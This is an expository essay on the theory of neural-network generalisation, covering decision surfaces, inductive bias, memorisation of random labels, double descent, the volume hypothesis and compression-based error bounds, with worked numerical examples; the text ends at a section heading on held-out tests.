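# When trained neural networks generalise, and what must be understood before they can be trusted with difficult decisions

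## What does it mean to call a trained network a fitted decision surface?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers using examples, such as photographs with the right labels or stretches of text with the words that follow them. People then use the function on inputs that were not among the examples. Generalisation means performing well on these new inputs. Face recognition, machine translation and chatbots all depend on it, but researchers can only partly explain why it happens as often as it does.

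Every trained network takes an input and returns an output, so we can picture it as a surface over the space of possible inputs, with the output as the height at each point. Training bends the surface until it passes close to the examples. The network's decision surface is this function from inputs to outputs, including the boundaries where its answer changes.

### A network small enough to check by hand

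A computer stores any input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two sensor readings from a pump make a point in a plane. A photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, with one brightness value per pixel, makes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which set off the present boom, entrants had to sort photographs of about 150,000 numbers each into 1,000 classes. The winning network had 62 million adjustable numbers, or parameters (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024, *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*).

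A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that without the kink at zero, any stack of layers would reduce to a single formula whose graph is flat.

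Take the pump. Let x₁ be its temperature and x₂ its vibration, each measured from the normal value in some convenient unit. An engineer has three records. One pump ran hot with little vibration, at (2, −3), and failed. Another ran cool but shook, at (−3, 2), and also failed. A third, at (−0.5, −0.5), kept running. No straight line can put the two failures on one side and the sound pump on the other, because the sound pump lies exactly midway between the failures. A network with two ReLU units can separate them:

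f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1

A positive output means "will fail". The three outputs are 1, 1 and −1, so all three answers are right. The boundary is where f equals zero. It rises along x₁ = 1 to (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1), then continues left along x₂ = 1. Each bend lies on a line where one of the two units switches on. These lines divide the plane into four regions, and the surface is flat on each.

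Larger ReLU networks have the same geometry, with more dimensions, tiles and folds. Each unit in the first layer contributes a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line, and the hyperplanes of later layers fold wherever they cross earlier ones. Balestriero and colleagues show a slice through the input space of a five-layer network that distinguishes Egyptian from Tabby cats. The slice contains an enormous number of tiles, and the boundary between the breeds is a single hyperplane from the last layer, folded repeatedly by the four layers before it. A network's design also limits the shapes its decision regions can take. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, define a decision region as the set of inputs on which the output lies above, or below, some threshold. They prove that for almost all networks with n inputs and a single hidden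 layer of n + 1 units, such a region has at most one bounded piece. With two inputs and three hidden units, then, no training will produce two separate bounded regions of "will fail".

Training sets the parameters by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the right answers. Suppose the last constant in the pump network starts at −3 instead of −1, and the target is +1 for a failure and −1 for a sound pump. The outputs are −1, −1 and −3. Each is 2 too low, so the loss, measured as the average squared error, is 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the constant is −4, so raising the constant lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves a parameter a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the constant rises to −2.6, the outputs are now 1.6 too low, and the loss falls to 2.56. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the constant approaches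 −1. This example holds the other eight parameters fixed, but real training moves all of them together, usually with slopes computed from a small batch of examples at a time.

### Training error, risk and the source of the data

How well the surface fits the examples and how well it will do later are separate quantities. Write μ for the source of the data, a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and its right answer y, and write ℓ for the loss on one pair. With n training examples, the training error is the average

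R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the risk is the average over everything the source would produce,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from μ.

The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f). Developers can compute R̂ from the training data, but they can only estimate R, using test examples that they kept out of training, because nobody has the whole of μ. The finished pump network has R̂ = 0, which makes it an exact fit, but its risk could be almost anything because three pumps provide very little information about pumps in general.

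Most theory relies on the same-source condition, which holds when training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution μ. Statisticians call such data i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Zhao calls the condition an idealisation, and it plainly is one, because hospitals buy new scanners and people change how they write. Distribution shift is any difference between μ and ν, the distribution of the inputs the network receives in use. When the two differ, the risk under ν is what matters.

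Risk is an average, so it can be low even when a network fails on every case of a rare kind. Suppose that kind makes up one case in 10,000 under μ. Counting each error as 1, those cases add 0.0001 to the risk, and a test on a thousand cases will most likely contain none of them. If the same kind makes up one case in ten under ν, it adds 0.1 to the risk, although the surface is unchanged. In terms of approximation, Zhao makes the general point that a function can match its target closely on average and still behave badly in regions that have very little probability under μ.

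### Language models as fitted functions

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, fits the same description. Its input is the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which the network converts into a list of numbers. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one twentieth gives 3.0. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) reports that GPT-2, a model from 2019, had over 1.5 billion parameters fitted in this way to more than 8 million documents.

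To produce an answer, software picks a token using the probabilities, appends it to the text and evaluates the function again. After this first stage of training, developers train the model further on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. These later stages adjust the parameters using a different loss and different data, but the result is still a function from texts to probabilities.

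The pump example does not fully carry over to language models, for two reasons. The text so far soon contains tokens the model itself produced, so its inputs in use do not come only from the source of the original documents. Also, most language models use a design called the transformer, whose surface is not strictly a patchwork of flat tiles. Balestriero and colleagues say their analysis does not fully cover transformers, although it does cover some of the networks they are built from.

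### Uncrumpling and direct fit

François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software library for neural networks, gave an influential geometric account of the fitted surface in a blog essay, *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). He treats every input and output as a point in a space and every layer as one simple transformation of that space. Together, the layers gradually separate the classes, much as a person might smooth out a crumpled ball of paper one movement at a time.

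The pump network does this in one step. Its hidden layer maps the two failures to (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the sound pump to (0, 0). A straight line can separate the failures from the sound pump in these new coordinates, but not in the original ones.

The paper in the metaphor stands for a manifold, a smooth sheet of lower dimension within a larger space. Watson and Chollet (2025), in *Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition*, develop the idea with handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, and almost none of them look like digits. Those that do are connected, in that one can morph any digit into any other through a series of images that all still look like digits. Averaging two digits pixel by pixel, however, usually produces a smudge. Anyone who says that a network interpolates (predicts inside the region its training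 data cover) or extrapolates (predicts outside it) therefore has to say in which space. On this account, a network works well when its examples cover the sheet densely, and *Deep Learning with Python* says that dense coverage matters most near decision boundaries.

Hasson and his co-authors came to a similar view from neuroscience, which they call direct fit. In direct fit, a network with very many parameters adjusts to very many examples, and predicts new cases from nearby old ones without an explicit model of what generated the data. They compare this with evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding the problems it solves.

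In their central demonstration, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units, about 180,600 weights in all, on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. When they tested it from −15 to 15, it predicted new points between −5 and 5 as well as the sine formula itself, but failed outside that range. They trained a second network to predict how a wave would continue, using frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 hertz but leaving out 3 and 4. It did well at 3 and 4 hertz and failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

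Hasson and colleagues then replaced the curve beyond −5 and 5 with an arbitrary one, made by a random walk, and trained the same network on points from the whole range. The network fitted the new curve accurately, where the sine formula would have been useless. They therefore advise widening the training data until little of practical interest lies outside it. They say this works only if the world has structure, the examples cover it densely and widely, the network has enough dimensions to encode it, the objective is the right one, and something keeps the fit from varying wildly between the points. They cite FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which also works on the faces of people who were not in its training data. They argue that the same network trained only on Western faces would do poorly on East Asian ones.

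Viewing a trained network as a fitted decision surface explains why more data and more varied data help, why networks succeed in fields where nobody can write down a formula, and why they can fail suddenly on inputs unlike their training examples. This view is also compatible with a network fitting its training examples exactly and still predicting well on new ones, which older textbooks gave little reason to expect.

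Calling a trained network a fitted decision surface leaves out the procedure it uses to compute its answers. A network that adds three-digit numbers correctly might in effect blend the answers to similar sums in its training data, or its layers might carry out something like column addition with carrying. Both procedures would give the same surface over the sums tried so far, but they would give different answers on longer numbers. The network is a fitted surface in either case, so we cannot tell from that description alone how far the fit extends.

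Hasson and colleagues go further, claiming that direct-fit networks do not learn rules for extrapolation and that any rule an observer finds inside one is a by-product of the training data. The sine experiments are weak evidence for such a general claim, because they show only that two networks, trained in a particular way, did not learn to compute a sine everywhere. Experiments would have to determine whether other networks on other tasks learn procedures that hold more widely. Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that language models may implicitly learn some syntax.

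Chollet reached a similar conclusion in 2017, that such networks generalise only locally, and he predicted that no amount of data would enable them to write programs from a written product description. That prediction was wrong, because language models now write working programs from such descriptions. He may have erred in treating the whole system as one continuous transformation. A language model runs its function repeatedly, and each time the software picks a definite token and feeds it back, so the complete process can branch and loop in ways that a single pass cannot.

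The Windows on Theory blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* makes a related complaint. It grants that the code and equations of deep learning are those of ordinary model fitting, but argues that training often looks more like teaching a student a skill. Its evidence is that networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of an image, learn internal representations that are useful for many other tasks. Researchers have also joined the early layers of such a network to the late layers of one trained on labels, with little loss in performance. These results are good evidence that training builds reusable intermediate descriptions of the input, but they do not identify the procedure that any given network runs.

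### Why examples never settle an unseen case

The trouble with procedures has a simpler cause, which an example with four points can show. If an input consists of two yes-or-no features, written as 0 or 1, there are four possible inputs. The training data give the answer 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0). What is the answer for (1, 1)?

"At least one feature is present" gives 1. "Exactly one feature is present" gives 0. Both rules fit the examples perfectly, and a network with two ReLU units can express either:

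f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5

On the three training points, f and g return the same values, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so any loss computed from those points is equal for both. At (1, 1), f returns 1.5 and g returns −0.5. If a learner ends up with f rather than g, the reason must be something other than the data, such as the network's design, its starting values or the training method. A learner's tendency to arrive at one function rather than another that fits the data equally well is called its inductive bias. Every learner that makes predictions for new inputs has one.

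The no-free-lunch theorems extend the example to any number of points. One version, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), assumes that every labelling of the inputs is equally likely. Every algorithm then has the same expected error on unseen inputs, (k − 1)/k for k classes. With two classes, that is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this does not rule out general-purpose learning, because the result depends entirely on assuming that all labellings are equally likely. They measure the complexity of a set of labels by the length of the shortest program that prints it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Almost all possible labellings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most about two in a million can be shortened by 20 bits. But using trained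 networks as compressors, the team stored the labels of real image collections and assorted tables in far less space than random labels would need. They also found that networks favour simple patterns, to some extent even before training. A learner with this preference can do well on data that have simple patterns.

This seems right as an answer to the pessimistic reading, but it helps less with any single unseen case. "At least one" and "exactly one" are both very short rules, so a general preference for simplicity does little to favour one over the other. If the two features are drugs that each relieve a symptom but are dangerous together, the output at (1, 1) is the only one that matters.

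### What makes a decision difficult

From here on, a decision is called difficult if errors have serious consequences, the relevant cases are rare or new, feedback comes late or never, or the choice changes what happens next. Difficulty in this sense doesn't depend on how intricate the boundary is. For example, separating two breeds of cat takes a boundary with a huge number of folds, but a mistake does no harm.

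If a phone misfiles a photograph, its owner loses a few seconds. When a doctor must choose between surgery and a drug for a patient with a tumour, the wrong choice can kill the patient. One of the two possible mistakes may also be much worse than the other, yet an average error counts them equally unless someone has defined ℓ to weight them differently. A phone sorts thousands of photographs that mostly resemble earlier ones, but the patient may have a combination of illnesses that hardly any past record contains. A network could therefore be wrong about all such patients with almost no effect on its measured risk.

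When a phone sorts a photo wrongly, its owner sees the mistake at once. The same is true of some tasks that Hasson and colleagues list as ones the brain learns through action, such as keeping one's balance or bringing food to the mouth, where every attempt plainly succeeds or fails. The doctor may wait five years to learn how the patient fared, and will never learn how the same patient would have fared on the other treatment, so there is no y for that outcome to put into the loss.

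Treating a patient also differs from labelling a photograph because the treatment changes the patient. If a hospital begins to follow a network's advice, the hospital's later records will describe people whom that advice has already affected, so those records will come from a different source than the ones that trained the network.

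## Why does a network that could memorise its data still predict new cases?

Networks with far more parameters than training examples often fit those examples exactly and still predict new cases well. Statisticians long advised against exact fits, reasoning that a function that fits every training example also fits every mistake in the examples, and so would predict new cases badly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes this warning from a standard textbook.

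### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether networks could memorise their data. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random class, which left no relation between image and label to learn. They left the networks, images and training settings unchanged. The networks still fitted the random labels, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels.

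| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also fitted the true labels exactly, so training error hardly differs between true and random labels. Only test accuracy differs, and with random labels it is 10%, the same as guessing. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, a larger network matched 95.20% of the random labels without any change to its settings. When the team randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks learned whatever pattern remained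 and memorised the rest. They still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

Classical learning theory explained small generalisation gaps by limits on what a model could fit. If a class of functions can match only a few of the possible labellings, a match with the actual labels is unlikely to be luck. The VC dimension measures such a class by the largest number of points to which it can give every possible labelling. Rademacher complexity measures it with coin flips:

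Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here H is the class of functions, each h(xᵢ) is +1 or −1, and each σᵢ is a fair coin flip worth +1 or −1. If H always contains a function that matches the coins, the complexity is 1, and the limit it places on the gap is too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues had in effect done this calculation on working networks and got an answer close to 1.

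*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why networks cannot be limited in practice to simple functions. If they were, the generalisation gap, which is the difference between risk and training error, would be small whatever the labels. Random labels make the risk high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it is nearly zero.

The difficulty affects more than these two measures. Inception's gap is about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the network, the images and the training method are the same. Any explanation that leaves out the labels must predict the same gap in both cases. Zhang and colleagues reject another classical idea, uniform stability, for this reason. It measures how much replacing one example can change a training method's result, and does not account for how the labels relate to the images.

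A network also doesn't have to be especially large to memorise its data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + p parameters can give any labels to any n distinct inputs of p numbers each. We first choose a direction along which every input has a different position, and number the inputs in order along it. We then give the network one ReLU unit per input, which switches on just before that input and stays on for all later ones. Input 1 activates only unit 1, so we can choose that unit's output weight to produce the right label. Input 2 activates units 1 and 2, so we choose unit 2's weight to correct the output for input 2. This doesn't affect input 1, because unit 2 is off for that input. We set the remaining weights in the same way. The direction takes p parameters, the switching points take n, and the output weights take another n. For CIFAR-10, which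 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the total is 103,072 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

Developers usually add regularisers, which discourage complicated fits. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, and random cropping varies each image slightly every time the network trains on it. With both, Inception reached 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test images, against 85.75% with neither. Regularisers accounted for about three of the network's 79 percentage points of accuracy above guessing. They also did not reliably prevent memorising, since the ImageNet network still matched about 90% of the random labels when trained with them.

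### Double descent and benign overfitting

As developers add parameters to a model, its test error first falls, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise in the training data. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit the training data exactly. With still more parameters, the error often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. Textbooks usually showed only the first fall and the rise.

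Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a pump's true temperature by multiplying each sensor's reading by a weight and adding the results. She has one training record, from a pump whose true temperature was 1 in some convenient unit. Its only sensor was faulty that day and read 0.1, so only a weight of 10 fits the record exactly. If the next pump's true temperature is also 1 and the sensor reads 1.2, the prediction is 12.

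If the engineer adds nine sensors that read 1 on both pumps, she has ten weights and one record, so there are infinitely many exact fits. The one with the smallest sum of squared weights puts 0.011 on the faulty sensor and 0.111 on each of the others, and it predicts 1.01 for the second pump. The extra weights let her choose among exact fits instead of having to accept the only one, however extreme, and a preference for small weights picks a good one.

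Wilson traces double descent back to 1989, three decades before it became well known in machine learning. He shows the same curve in an image network as its layers widen and in a linear model as it gains weakly informative features. In both, the number of parameter directions that the data determine rises until the model fits the training data exactly, then falls, even though the total number of parameters keeps growing.

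Wilson uses the term "benign overfitting" for a model that can fit pure noise exactly but generalises well when the data have structure. Other researchers use it more narrowly, for a model that fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. Zhang's networks clearly meet Wilson's definition, but they meet the narrower one less clearly, because their test error rose with each increase in the share of random labels.

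### A polynomial that can fit anything but favours low powers

Wilson argues that neither phenomenon is special to neural networks. His main example is a polynomial of very high order,

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a_J x^J,

trained to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ aⱼ², with γ > 1.

The second part penalises higher powers more heavily. Wilson gives the misfit so much weight that the polynomial must pass almost exactly through the data, so the penalty mainly affects which of the near-exact fits is chosen.

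With γ = 10, powers up to the fifth, and three examples, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the functions x, x³ and x⁵ all fit the examples exactly. Their penalties are 10, 1,000 and 100,000. The exact fit with the lowest penalty, 9.90, is 0.990x + 0.0099x³ + 0.0001x⁵, which is very nearly a straight line and gives 0.496 at x = 0.5. It has a lower penalty than x alone because the coefficients are squared, so very small ones add little.

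Suppose we add two more examples, (−0.5, −0.125) and (0.5, 0.125). The line no longer fits. The exact fit with the lowest penalty is now about 0.003x + 0.985x³ + 0.012x⁵, almost a pure cubic. The penalty brings in higher powers only when the data require them, so nobody had to choose the right order in advance.

With 150 powers, Wilson's polynomial gives sensible curves on both simple and complicated data and can also fit pure noise exactly. He also compared a second-order polynomial, a fifteenth-order polynomial, and a fifteenth-order polynomial with the rising penalty on training sets of many sizes. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as either of the others in every case. Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that ranks whole functions by how probable they are before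 any data are seen.

Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. It favours some functions over others but keeps them all available, whereas a hard bias rules some out, as when a designer forces an image network to treat every part of the picture in the same way. The range of functions a model could fit therefore does not determine whether it will generalise. The polynomial could fit random labels, but would do so only if someone supplied them. Wilson adds that older mathematical guarantees already allow for such preferences.

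He argues convincingly that the two phenomena are not unique to networks. But the polynomial's preference came from a penalty he added to the loss. The networks in the table had no such penalty, and Inception still classified 86% of new images correctly, so its preference must have come from somewhere else.

### Gradient descent as the source

One possible explanation is the training method. In the engineer's example, suppose gradient descent starts with all ten weights at zero. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its sensor's reading. The faulty sensor read a tenth of what the others read, so its weight stays at a tenth of theirs. Training therefore ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the training objective doesn't reward small weights. Researchers call this an implicit bias, and Zhang and colleagues pointed to it in linear models.

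*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes a widespread belief that something similar explains why deep networks generalise, but says the theory is still limited. In a deep network the slopes change as the weights change, so the simple argument about proportions no longer works. The best-known version of the idea attributes generalisation to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which uses small random batches of data. But the randomness seems to matter little, since Wilson reports that gradient descent on the full data trained large image networks nearly as well.

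### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed that the training method plays a secondary role in generalisation. They first showed that a network can fit its training data exactly and still predict new cases badly. They trained small networks to fit 11 examples and get five test examples wrong. One of their larger networks could fit its training images perfectly and misclassify all 10,000 test images. Ordinary training never seems to produce such a network.

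Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. According to the volume hypothesis, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that do not, so almost any search will land on a good one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that if one region of good fit is twice as wide as another along each of N parameters, its volume is 2^N times as large, which is about a million times for 20 parameters. Wide regions also tend to contain simpler functions, because their weights can be specified with less precision. But *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also notes that many small regions can together have more volume than a large one.

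To test the idea, Chiang and colleagues used guess-and-check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until the resulting network fits all the training examples. Each guess is independent of the earlier ones, so if the final network generalises, the training method cannot be the reason. They tested a network of more than 10,000 parameters on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Guess-and-check scored about as well as SGD on new images.

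Two conditions limit the result. The experiments used at most 32 training examples, because guessing quickly becomes impractical as examples are added. With two classes, labels chosen by coin flip would match all 32 about once in four billion attempts. The experiments also compared networks with similar training loss, computed after putting the weights on a common scale. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this matching, since most networks found by guessing have a higher loss.

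Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang's team had also started SGD from weights drawn between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss and its slopes nearly vanish as soon as the network classifies every example correctly. Training then stalls with the boundary still very close to some examples. Guess-and-check avoids this problem because, in a ReLU network without added constants, rescaling a layer leaves the classifications unchanged.

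Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check to separate zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With the original starting weights, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guess-and-check networks 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3%. Running SGD on networks found by guess-and-check improved nearly all of them, even though they already fitted every training image.

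On this task, guessing the class is right 50% of the time, a random network that fits the training data exactly about 83%, and a network trained with SGD 96%. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore comes from the network's design, and SGD removes about three quarters of the remaining errors, though neither team stresses this split. Wider layers helped SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check. The wider networks that SGD found also kept their decision boundary further from the examples, which suggests how SGD helps. Extra layers tended to hurt both methods on these tiny training sets.

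Theorists have since settled a simplified case, matrix factorisation, in which the learner recovers a table of numbers from partial information by writing it as a product of several matrices, much like a stack of layers. A 2025 proof shows that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices become wider, while gradient descent does not. It also shows that guess-and-check generalises better with more matrices. This result for depth conflicts with Peleg and Hein's measurements, but they had only a few images per class and suspected that with more data, depth would help guess-and-check too.

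Differences in the amount of data may also explain the other disagreements. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that the unfavourable tests used a few dozen examples, while a recent study by other researchers favoured the hypothesis using methods from molecular physics on much larger sets. They examined the range between, with 30, 300 and 600 examples in ten classes. Blind guessing cannot find weights that fit 600 examples, since random labels would all be correct with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. So they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which flips a few weights at a time and makes moves towards frequently visited levels of accuracy less likely. They estimated how many weight settings produce each level from the strength of the correction needed to visit all levels equally often.

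In their experiments, SGD's advantage over a randomly chosen network that fits the training data exactly generally shrank as the training set grew. This is a plausible way to reconcile the conflicting results, but the networks were small, every weight was either +1 or −1, and 600 examples are still very few. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also notes that the original guess-and-check tests covered only very simple tasks, and suggests singular learning theory as another way to study such volumes.

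### Lifting a small network into a large one

These experiments don't explain why good fits take up so much volume. Madhow and Wang (2026) give a proof for ReLU networks in *Deep lifts*. Their learner draws a network at random from all those of width W and depth D that fit the training data to within a tolerance τ, with every weight between −M and M. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but they chose it because it doesn't favour any of these networks over the others, so any ability to generalise must come from the network's design.

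Suppose the truth is close to what some much smaller network computes, with width w and depth d. Then, with high probability, the randomly drawn large network is wrong by more than τ on at most a fraction of new inputs of about

wdWD / n,

leaving out logarithms and factors for the sizes of input and output. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The number of examples required therefore depends partly on the size of the small network, although the learner has no information about it.

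The proof compares two volumes. It extends the small network to depth D with layers that pass its values along, then places it inside the large one. In each layer, w units copy the small network and the other W − w are spare. The spare units have strongly negative constants and only tiny weights from the copying units, so their sums are negative and ReLU turns them into zero.

A spare unit that always outputs zero has no influence on later layers, so the weights leading out of it can take any values. If each layer has 1,000 units, 10 of them copying units, then 990,000 of the million weights into a layer are free. Only the 10,000 that lead out of copying units, along with the layer's constants, need particular values. One small network therefore corresponds to a huge number of large networks that compute almost the same function. Madhow and Wang call each of these large networks a lift.

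In an earlier version of this argument, Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) assumed that weights come from a finite list, so they could count the lifts. With continuous weights, fixing even one weight exactly reduces the volume to zero. Madhow and Wang therefore let each copied weight vary within a narrow interval, and require the small network to be stable, meaning that such small changes barely affect its output. The lifts then occupy roughly 1/q^(wWD) of the whole space, where wWD is about the number of restricted weights and q reflects how narrow their intervals are. This fraction is small, but it would be far smaller if all of the roughly W²D weights were restricted.

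The other volume is that of bad networks that fit the data by luck. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). At t = 0.1 and n = 100, the chance is about one in 38,000. On average, bad exact fits therefore take up at most a fraction e^(−tn) of the space. Each new example lowers this limit, while the lifts of the small network continue to fit. Once tn exceeds wWD × log q by a modest margin, the lifts take up much more of the space than the bad fits, so a random draw from the exact fits will almost certainly avoid the bad ones. Dividing wWD × log q by n gives the error rate. The extra factor d comes from log q, because small changes to weights can grow from layer to layer.

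Madhow and Wang extend the theorem to data in which m labels are wrong. They add a component to the small network that produces a very narrow spike at each mislabelled point, so the combined network fits the wrong labels exactly and agrees with the truth almost everywhere else. This component is used only in the proof, and real networks need not contain anything like it. The guaranteed error rate becomes about W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, this guaranteed rate cannot fall below roughly Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

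The main rate also rises with W and D. The theorem shows that an oversized network need not predict badly, but it does not explain why larger networks often predict better than smaller ones. Peleg and Hein's results for width suggest that this benefit may come from gradient descent.

### Simple in the network's sense

All these explanations depend on the learner's preference matching the truth. In the engineer's example, spreading the weight over ten sensors worked because nine of them were sound. If the quantity to be predicted had been ten times the first sensor's reading, the right answer for the second pump would have been 12, and the preference for small weights would have given 1.01. If the first three points given to Wilson's polynomial had come from x⁵, the right answer at 0.5 would have been 0.03, but the preferred fit gives 0.496. Madhow and Wang require that some small, stable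 ReLU network be close to the truth, and no such network exists when every possible image is labelled at random.

For this reason, Pakman and colleagues regard volume in weight space as a consequence of a bias towards simplicity, not a rival explanation. The network alone determines which functions take up most of that space, but whether an exact fit to the training data generalises well depends on the correct answers for cases outside the training set.

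A rule that is simple for a person is not always simple for a network, and vice versa. The rule "yes above this threshold, no below it" takes one line to state, but a ReLU network's output has no jumps, so the network can only approximate the rule with a steep ramp. Madhow and Wang need a separate theorem for such rules, in which the small network may be wrong on a small share of inputs. When the true rule is simple for only one of the two, an exact fit to the training data does not reveal the mismatch, which shows up only on examples kept out of training.

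## How much do theorems and tests guarantee about new cases from the same source?

Nobody can check directly whether a learner's inductive bias suits the truth, but developers can put a numerical limit on a network's risk. They can calculate one from the training error and the size of the trained network, or test the network on examples kept out of training. Either limit depends on the same-source condition, and either can fail, with a small probability δ, because the sample was unrepresentative.

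### A limit calculated from the training data

Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as counting each error as 1. According to the countable-hypothesis bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

for every function h on a list at once. "Countable" means that the functions can form a list, which is true of everything a computer can store. R(h) is the risk, R̂(h) the training error on n examples, and the logarithms are natural. P(h) is a weight that somebody gives to each function before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1.

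The proof starts with one function chosen before seeing the data. Its training error is an average of n independent results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the probability that the training error falls below the risk by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). But a learner picks its function after seeing the data, so the limit has to hold for every function it might have picked. We therefore divide the permitted failure probability δ among the functions, giving each function h the share δP(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. The shares add up to at most δ, so the probability that the limit fails for at least one function on the list is at most δ.

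A function with a small weight gets a small share of δ, so it needs a wider margin. Wilson points out that the weights need not match the truth, or even the learner's own preferences. If the weights are badly chosen, the limit still holds but is looser.

A useful choice of P gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. If a compressed file of C bits stores the trained network h, its weight P(h) can be about 2^(−C), and log 1/P(h) is then about C log 2, plus a small extra term for marking where the file ends. Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, then put its training error and the size of the compressed file into the formula. The network's design doesn't count towards C if the developers settled it before training.

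With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and δ = 0.05, the cost is as follows.

| Size of the stored network | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8 percentage points |
| 16,000 bits | 33 percentage points |
| 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes) | 100 percentage points |
| 320 million bits (ten million parameters of 32 bits each) | about 4,700 percentage points |

Because of the square root, using sixteen times as many bits to describe the network adds four times as much to the limit on its error rate. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a limit above that is useless, or "vacuous". Ten million uncompressed parameters give a vacuous limit. For the limit to be useful, the network has to fit the data and still do so after severe compression.

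Unlike older theory based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, the bound can also give a useful limit for a network trained on true labels and none for one trained on random labels. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A network that fits them exactly can reproduce them all from the images, so it almost certainly cannot be stored in a file much shorter than 166,000 bits. The bound then adds at least 107 points, which leaves no useful limit. A network trained on the true labels may compress much further, which would make the bound smaller.

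PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, use fewer bits by describing a whole region of good weights instead of one exact setting. A wider region takes fewer bits to specify, as in the volume hypothesis.

### A limit from a held-out test

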